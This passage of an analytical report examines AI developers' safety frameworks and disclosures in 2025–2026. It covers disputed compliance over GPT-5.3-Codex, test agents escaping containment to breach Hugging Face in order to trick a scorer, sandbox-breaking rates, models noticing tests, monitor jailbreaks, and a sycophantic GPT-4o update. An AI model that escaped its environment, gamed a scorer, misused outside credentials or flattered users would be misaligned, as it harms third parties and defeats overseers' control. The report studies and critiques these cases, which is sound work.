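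Honest revision is more plausible than the 75% figure might suggest. Companies wrote their first frameworks when nobody had much experience of testing for catastrophic risks, and if the promises in them were too ambitious, sincere corrections would mostly weaken them. Some changes that Zhu codes as weakening are reasonable replacements. For example, Anthropic used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements to a model, and now it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. But a company that believed in its corrections would have no obvious reason to describe the weakening ones less clearly than the others.

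Legal caution would lead companies to write narrower promises as those promises become enforceable, and a few changes fit this pattern. Microsoft halved how often it promised to review its framework, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on its model's rate of dishonesty with general wording about acceptable "systemic risk", a term from the EU code. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document with less specific wording. But the timing counts against this explanation, because weakening changes made up a larger share of changes to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect (78%) than afterwards (72%). Companies could have been preparing for regulation, but Anthropic first weakened its pause commitment more than a year before the law applied.

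Competition seems to explain the changes to the pause commitments better than ratings or law do. Three of the four companies now refer to rivals in the relevant clauses, and Anthropic's stated reason is that it can't act alone if the rest of the industry won't act with it. Its later behaviour is consistent with that reason, but also with merely finding the argument convenient. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. All three make this conditional on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None has promised to pause first, and their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ends.

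These revisions also make it harder to judge whether companies keep their commitments. Zhu notes that an auditor who uses only the current text accepts every earlier weakening as the baseline. If Anthropic trained a highly capable model before its security was ready while a rival was close behind, it would break its 2023 promise but might fully comply with its 2026 one.

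## Well-documented releases that were later found wanting

People read a company's safety documents most closely after something goes wrong, when they can compare the documents with what happened. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 allow this comparison. Three involve OpenAI, which documents its models more fully than most developers, and one involves xAI, which documents its models in little detail. The documents may not have covered the product or activity that caused the trouble, the tests may have missed it, the safeguards may have failed, or the company may have broken its own rules. Only the last is a compliance failure, and it's the hardest to establish from outside the company.

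### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed promise

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a High model removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model could do so, but the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one test, it completed 80% of the simulated attacks on a network, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI therefore could not rule the capability out and applied safeguards as a precaution.

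The card, released with the model on February 5, 2026, reports failures in some of those safeguards. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. They found six jailbreaks that each worked on all six forbidden requests in a set, and 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something and didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute built another general-purpose jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, reasoning that such jailbreaks are difficult to find and that anyone using one would face detection and possible loss of access.

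These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against the model itself, in case it acts deceptively or sabotages research when the company uses it heavily for its own work. Within days of the release, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against the model itself. If true, this would also violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

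Some of the evidence for the allegation came from the card, where OpenAI wrote that it monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact. This monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require those protections in this case. In a note in the card, it said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of OpenAI's experts.

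OpenAI's lack of a robust test for long-range autonomy, which it admitted in the card, weakens this defence. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy only as a research category, for risks that did not yet meet the criteria for formal tracking, so outsiders had no established threshold to check. The card also contains some evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. The US government's CAISI saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

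OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous isn't absurd. In April 2025, well before this release, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the disputed safeguards for large-scale internal use. That reading favours the critics, but the "probably" suggests the text could have been clearer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was more certain, saying the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, though Gallagher isn't neutral, since he writes for the Midas Project. The Midas Project also objects that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing a model that triggered it, and that objection is hard to rebut.

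There is no sign that the model did harm as a result. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of covert deception. Apollo also found that the model was much better than its predecessors at sabotage when instructed to attempt it. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. This makes the question of internal safeguards more important, whatever the framework required.

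The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling on the dispute appears to have followed. If the critics are right, OpenAI's failure was in compliance rather than documentation, since the card disclosed both the monitoring gap and OpenAI's reading of the rule. The Midas Project would have had much less evidence against a developer that disclosed nothing about its internal monitoring.

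### The breach of Hugging Face

Five months later, inadequate monitoring of internal work had more serious consequences. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity and has released, and an unreleased research prototype, which led the effort.

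| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models under test reaching the open internet |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity by agents, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 8–13 | The agents carry out the main part of the attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
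| July 19–20 | OpenAI receives an internal alert and finds that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The first two entries are the most damaging for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* covers the sighting in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the alert in June. Both accounts come from OpenAI's own report, in which the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Staff examined a warning and judged that work could continue, much as NASA's engineers and managers did with the damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

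The outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, added a great deal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two groups received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and spoke to OpenAI's staff. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and found that 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to their test without solving the problems as intended, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This corrected the usual explanation, based on early accounts, that the agents were stealing the answers.

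However, OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13. That excludes the warnings in May and June, when OpenAI's staff had the best chance to intervene. The public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions, and *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that this account includes none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Readers can therefore learn very little about why nobody stopped the agents, although the agents' behavior is documented in detail.

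The main fault was in the safeguards around testing. In an August letter, state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. In the Codex card, OpenAI had described a monitoring system covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on what it considered the riskiest work and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Both statements can be true, but the first could easily have led readers to think that OpenAI was watching its models more closely than it was.

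The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the fault lay in how OpenAI built the models as well as in how it contained them.

OpenAI said its models were running without the safeguards in its public products. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. If so, outside tests of the released product would not have helped predict the breach. System cards have a similar limitation, because they mostly describe a model about to reach customers, while this failure happened inside the company and largely involved a model that no customer could use.

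The Future of Life Institute also missed the containment problem when it rated OpenAI. Its summer index, published in the same month as the breach, credited the company with strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment. That judgement may well have been right, but containing a model during internal tests is a different practice from letting outsiders test it, and is much harder to observe.

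### Whether the models had crossed the Critical threshold

The breach also raised the question of whether the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), several critics said the models appeared to have reached that level. If they had, the framework required OpenAI to halt their further development.

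The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the agents crossed the threshold. They worked for days without human direction and used previously unknown flaws. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought they had crossed it on a plain reading of the text, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require a more serious type of flaw than those they exploited. One successful attack also doesn't show that a model could break into "many" defended systems, which the first condition requires but the second does not.

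OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's question about the threshold. It later confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it described another model as the first designated Critical, which implies that the research prototype never received that rating. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how OpenAI assessed the prototype or whether it applied its threshold properly.

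Johnston also returned to the Codex dispute. OpenAI had argued in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly had it, so the extra safeguards should have applied to them even on OpenAI's own reading. This complaint is stronger than the original one. It shows that OpenAI hadn't closed the monitoring gap by the time its models could exploit it, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

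Regulators responded faster than they had in February, although the law did not clearly cover the incident. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the breach, and The Next Web noted that European reporting rules might not cover the unreleased model either. California's Attorney General still opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex, although the office said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

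OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to extend the law to require monitoring and stronger security while companies train and test models. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change might improve safety but would also burden smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

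### The Astra pause

OpenAI's handling of its next major model, Astra, is better evidence that a published framework can affect what a company does. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

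OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, and estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was Critical. During one evaluation, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws, and in other tests it had built working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI also said that Astra's new safeguards were now good enough for release.

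The framework seems to have influenced these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown, and OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence that no outsider had seen. It could have kept testing until it was sure, or announced nothing. In February, it had taken the opposite approach to uncertainty about autonomy.

But the breach makes it hard to isolate the framework's effect, because OpenAI might have taken many of the same precautions without a framework. It had already halted some training for two weeks after the attack, including some of Astra's, and it cited both the breach and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. By August 7, state attorneys general had demanded answers, and another escape would have been disastrous for the company.

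The pause was also narrower than the framework's promise of a halt suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, but OpenAI continued work on Astra that met the new controls. That may comply with the text, since OpenAI could specify the controls and then resume whatever satisfied them. But OpenAI wrote the controls, decided which work met them and judged when they were sufficient. The episode shows that a framework can slow a company down, at least when a recent disaster gives it another reason to slow down, but not that the framework would restrain the company if it badly wanted to go ahead.

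### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

GPT-4o had a more ordinary problem in April 2025, which resulted from what OpenAI had chosen to test. An update made the model, then the default in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

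GPT-4o's system card dated from August 2024 and described an earlier version of the model. OpenAI had since changed the model's personality several times and described such updates in short release notes. Someone who read the card in April 2025 would therefore have learned little about how the current model responded to users.

OpenAI's own unusually specific account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the standard tests looked good and that a small number of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it chose to trust the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI thought the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users'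 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should act, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI hadn't turned that into a test that could block a release. A rater could reasonably have given OpenAI credit for publishing this aim, even though the company wasn't systematically checking whether its models met it.

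OpenAI accepted the criticism and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers looked good. The main fault was in the tests, and discounting the expert testers made it worse. Someone at the company had noticed a warning sign in time, as with the June alert before the Hugging Face breach. Longer documentation would have helped in either case only if it had made the people in charge take the warning more seriously.

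### Grok's text tests and its image abuse

xAI's documents had even less to do with the harm that followed. The company published model cards for Grok 4 in August 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. Both concern language models. They concentrate on whether the model refuses harmful requests, including when users try to jailbreak it, and also cover honesty and dangerous scientific knowledge. Neither reports tests of how Grok generates or edits images, which xAI offered as a separate feature.

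Around the New Year, users of the social network X began using that feature to make sexualised pictures of real people. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported on January 14 that California's Attorney General was investigating xAI over allegations that thousands of such images of women and children had been created without their consent. X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then said in mid-January that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

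X made that change within weeks, so the necessary safeguard was probably feasible before the abuse began. The cards don't show whether xAI had tested for this kind of abuse. The documents were therefore too narrow in scope, and the safeguards on the image feature were clearly inadequate. xAI didn't obviously breach its safety framework, because such frameworks mainly deal with catastrophic risks, and the abuse, though widespread and serious, wasn't catastrophic in that sense.

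xAI does face a separate accusation of breaking its framework. Its August 2025 version contained the numerical limit on dishonesty that the company dropped in June 2026. Under that limit, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Grok 4.1 Thinking later came in at 49%, just under the limit.

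xAI's argument resembles the one OpenAI made about GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases, a model appeared to trigger a rule, and the company then explained that the rule had a narrower scope than its critics thought. One might expect a numerical limit to be harder to escape than OpenAI's vaguer wording, since any reader can see that 71.9 is more than 50. But the number only helps if the company can't also decide which models it applies to.

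xAI's record fits the idea that poor documentation and poor practice go together, as it discloses less than most of its competitors and its image safeguards failed badly. The three OpenAI cases fit it less well. But OpenAI's fuller documents also gave critics more promises to check, and they are the reason anyone can describe its faults in such detail.

### Reports that expose their developers' faults

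Some developers publish unflattering results about their own models before any outsider complains. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models broke the rules of a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

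A company that never ran such a test could appear safer only because it hadn't looked for the problem, so the 39% rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness. The fall to 3.1% is the kind of change that careful work should produce, if Anthropic used the earlier result to improve later models.

Some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment test.

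OpenAI has published a similar comparison. After the Hugging Face breach, it built tests that gave models an incentive to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard or impossible task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The two companies' figures don't show that Mythos 5 was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests had different tasks, incentives and definitions of a violation.

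Both companies reported the bad figure for an older model beside a much better one for its successor. This is useful, but it's also good advertising for the new model, so it is only moderate evidence of candour. The same is true of OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), which disclosed that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI had paused access to the model, and it described the new tests and training it had developed in response.

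Disclosures without such a good outcome are stronger evidence of candour. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had overlooked the gap in its classifier. The admission counts in favour of its reporting but against its monitoring. A single "safety" score would combine the two and could hide both.

### How failures come to light

All four cases are here because something went wrong or a critic made a serious allegation. They can show that a company can publish a detailed system card and still have weak containment, or publish a rule without testing for it, but they can't show how often either happens. Estimating the frequency would require the same information about releases that caused no trouble, including any in which the company had poor safeguards and was lucky.

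Which companies appear in this list also depends partly on what they disclosed. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute drew heavily on OpenAI's own card. Most of what is known about the faulty tests behind the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI's explanation. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, but the warnings in May and June became public through OpenAI's report. The Grok images are the exception, since people could see them on a public social network whatever xAI published.

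Internal failures at companies that publish little are much less likely to become known. Such a company might have ignored a similar alert during a test, and outsiders might never have heard about it if its agents had not reached anyone else's systems. Journalists and watchdogs also watch popular products and famous companies more closely, so finding three cases from OpenAI and none from, for example, Mistral is weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless.

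A fairer comparison would use releases chosen before anyone knew how they had turned out, some from companies with full documentation and some from companies with thin documentation. Investigators would also see the internal alerts and staff decisions behind each release.

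## What surveys, late reports and employees reveal about unpublished practice

Developers sometimes publish test results long after a launch, or are more frank in a questionnaire than in a system card. Former employees sometimes describe what they saw. These accounts can reveal careful work that a company never wrote up and weaknesses that its documents don't mention.

### Test results that came out after the model

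Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental, said it had already tested the model's safety, and promised a card once the model was generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and a longer technical report in June. In the report's tests for dangerous capabilities, the model crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

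Google does seem to have had a real testing programme despite the missing card, so a rater who relied on published evidence in early April would have underestimated it. The later reports are less useful for judging the decision to release, because that judgment depends on what Google knew on the day it gave the public access. Results published in June don't establish that. Outsiders would also have wanted to hear about an early-warning result at once.

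xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card either. When critics suggested that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks denied it. The card that xAI published six weeks later supports Hendrycks, since it reports tests of the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. It also describes filters meant to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. But it describes them as of August, which leaves open how well they protected the model at launch. A question-and-answer test of biological knowledge is cheap to run. It shows that someone looked, while a careful developer would also have acted on the answer before release.

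DeepSeek took longer, releasing its R1 model in January 2025 and publishing a detailed safety evaluation in September. The evaluation came out alongside a paper on R1 in *Nature*, after the journal's reviewers had asked for more information. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It found that R1 was safer with the extra risk controls in DeepSeek's own service, which people who download the model don't get.

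That is a useful and fairly candid result. However, the evaluation mostly concerns harmful answers, and its date doesn't show that DeepSeek had these findings when it released the model for anyone to download. The reviewers may also deserve some of the credit. Thorough testing done because a journal asked for it shows that a company is able to test, but not that it would have done so anyway.

### Assessments that only regulators see

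Chinese developers also do unpublished safety work for a regulator. Before a company offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. A technical document from 2024 gives an idea of what the assessments contain. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable to human checkers.

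If unlawful content appears after launch, providers must also remove it, retrain the model where necessary and report the incident to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI services, but the institute notes that it doesn't mention frontier AI risks.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have therefore probably done more testing than their public documents show, which would fit the good refusal scores of Alibaba's and Z.ai's models. But a filing shows only that a company met a minimum standard, and this one mainly concerns what a chatbot says, so it would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or could evade human control. Like a mandatory safety framework, a mandatory filing can't distinguish careful companies from others.

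### Safety research that stays inside the company

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, states with confidence that the leading Western developers choose to leave at least some of their safety work unpublished. It explains why with much less confidence, and calls itself speculative in places.

Some accounts from current and former employees are favourable. Calvin French-Owen, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had more people working on safety than its critics might guess. He said they mostly dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and people seeking help with biological weapons, and that most of their work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both statements can be true,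 because building a filter for a product seldom produces a research paper.

Other accounts suggest that companies hold back bad news. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of highly advanced AI and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what to publish.

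The essay also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Two Anthropic researchers said that staff at their company were largely free to publish but had to weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

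These reasons for not publishing have opposite effects on how safe a company looks. If staff are too busy to write up routine safeguards, the company is more careful than its documents suggest. If managers are more willing to publish solutions than unsolved problems, its published research will make it look safer than it is. According to the essay, ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of the unpublished work. Even so, a small amount of suppressed bad news could matter more than all the routine work, such as filter maintenance, that goes unreported.

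### What developers told the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers to the survey behind its Summer 2026 index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and some of their answers include information that their public documents don't.

OpenAI answered in the survey that outside testers finished their safety tests after many of the company's teams had begun using the model in their normal work. Tests that end just before a public release come too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company, as the Hugging Face breach did.

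OpenAI's answer doesn't mean that it skipped its own tests, and the company could have left the question blank. In response, the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate internal risks before broad internal use, but it didn't recommend this to companies that hadn't answered. The institute's summary calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the order of events, although another company answered "before" in the published responses. Admitting a weakness can thus hurt a company more than staying silent, at least until raters start to treat a blank answer as a bad one.

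OpenAI also disclosed that it had not retrained GPT-5.5 to be good at dangerous tasks, a test that would show how capable a determined attacker could make the model. It said it skipped the test because it doesn't release this model's weights, and that it had run such tests on a model whose weights it did release. That distinction is sensible, and OpenAI's explanation lets readers challenge it.

Google DeepMind revealed that it made what it called "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release, and that the model's card didn't mention these changes. Yet it selected the answer that its documentation described all such changes. It pointed to the fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship model under its safety framework. Such changes probably make little difference in most cases, but the GPT-4o update that flattered users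 combined changes that had each looked beneficial. Google also decides for itself which models are new enough to need a full report.

The survey also shows how much control developers keep over outside testers' findings. At OpenAI, pre-release results are confidential unless the company approves their publication, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into a system card. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries and also has the final say, so a card's section on outside testing is still the developer's text. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment never depends on their conclusions.

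This kind of control doesn't always distort the findings. METR published its own account of one OpenAI evaluation and reported that the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions. OpenAI said that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so part of the secrecy comes from the testers.

The companies also described how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. OpenAI said implementation was in progress, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially in place, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework. These answers may not show which company is furthest along, because nobody outside the companies checked them and a company with strict standards might call a framework unfinished when another would call it complete. Elsewhere in the same report, the institute lists Google's implementation as in progress.

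Z.ai's answers suggest that a company may instead do more than it publishes. It has published no framework and told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. But it ticked every element of emergency response on the survey's list, including a live drill in the past year and a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it had an internal plan for controlling highly advanced AI but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and solutions were still uncertain.

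If all this is true, Z.ai is much better prepared for emergencies than its public documents suggest. But ticking a box takes no effort, and an admission like OpenAI's is easier to believe because the company had nothing obvious to gain from inventing it.

### Whistleblowing policies and what happened to people who complained

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta don't, but both gave the institute unpublished details. Meta said it was developing a way for staff to anonymously report breaches of its safety framework, and Google DeepMind said its arrangements had not changed since the previous year's survey.

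The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy lists forbidden forms of retaliation. It gave a zero wherever it found no information. Separately, it collected publicly reported cases of retaliation, leaks and attempts to silence staff.

| Company | Full policy public? | Policy score | Cases the institute describes |
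|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | No recent case known |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | Several employment claims against Google, including one by a DeepMind engineer that Google disputes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Firing of an executive who had opposed a planned product, and earlier disputes over contracts |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | Enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against a former director |
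| xAI | No | 1.0 | Anonymous leak about a project to train Grok on employees' faces |
| Alibaba | No | 0.5 | Firing of an employee who had reported a sexual assault |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | None found |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | None found |

Google's score shows how public documents can leave out a company's practices. It was slightly higher than OpenAI's, mainly because of Google's survey answers. Google would have looked much worse on public evidence alone, even with the same policy.

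The institute's reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The clearest case is Meta, which obtained an emergency ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's policy scored high for banning retaliation but zero for exceptions to non-disparagement agreements, so a reader who checked the individual scores could have seen this weakness.

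The other mismatches are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired the executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, but the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. The DeepMind engineer alleges that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against military work for Israel, and Google denies firing him for his opinions. A Google sales employee said she had suffered for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims. Alibaba's case dates from 2021, when the company fired the woman who had made the accusation, saying she was "spreading false information". It also fired ten colleagues who had publicised her accusation.

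These disputes are evidence of how managers treat people who cause trouble, and managers probably treat people who report safety problems somewhat similarly. But none of the disputes began with a report about a dangerous AI model, so they can't show whether an engineer who reported a skipped test would be protected.

Companies with better policies appear to have worse records in the table, where three of the four highest scorers seem to have broken the spirit of their own rules. This is more likely to reflect detection bias than worse practices. Google and Meta employ far more people than DeepSeek or Mistral, English-language journalists watch them more closely, and their former staff can go to court. The institute also notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. An empty record may therefore mean that there was nothing to report or that people were afraid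 to speak.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many whistleblowing reports they receive and what happens to them. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the institute, but none of the nine AI developers scored any points for measuring whether its system works.

When the survey asked which concerns each policy explicitly covers, OpenAI did not select misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public, or discrepancies between public claims and internal practice. Its policy scored 2 out of 10 on protecting reports of these problems, while Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 10. Staff might still be able to report them under another heading, such as a breach of the law. But an employee who knew that a system card was wrong would get less help from OpenAI's written policy than from those of its main competitors.

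### The resignation of the man who led OpenAI's safety reports

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken.

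Robinson mainly objects to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

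In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he described his colleagues as smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He said they lacked time because the company "sprints from one launch to the next", and argued that new rules and laws would not be enough to fix this.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Those are specific improvements, and OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra that summer. But it didn't really answer Robinson's complaint about the pace of work and the habit of fixing things afterwards. The fixes it listed were made after a breach, which is consistent with his description.

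Robinson's resignation is strong evidence that a company can publish detailed reports while taking what their lead author considers too little care. In the published accounts of his essay, he doesn't claim that the reports were false. A report can describe the tests accurately even when the company allows too little time to act on the results, and readers of the report couldn't tell.

His testimony is much weaker evidence about whether fuller documentation goes with better practice across the industry. He said that AI companies in general were not "nearly careful enough", and he worked at only one of them during those years. OpenAI could be far less careful than a nuclear plant operator and still be more careful than a competitor that publishes almost nothing.

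### The dismissal of three safety researchers

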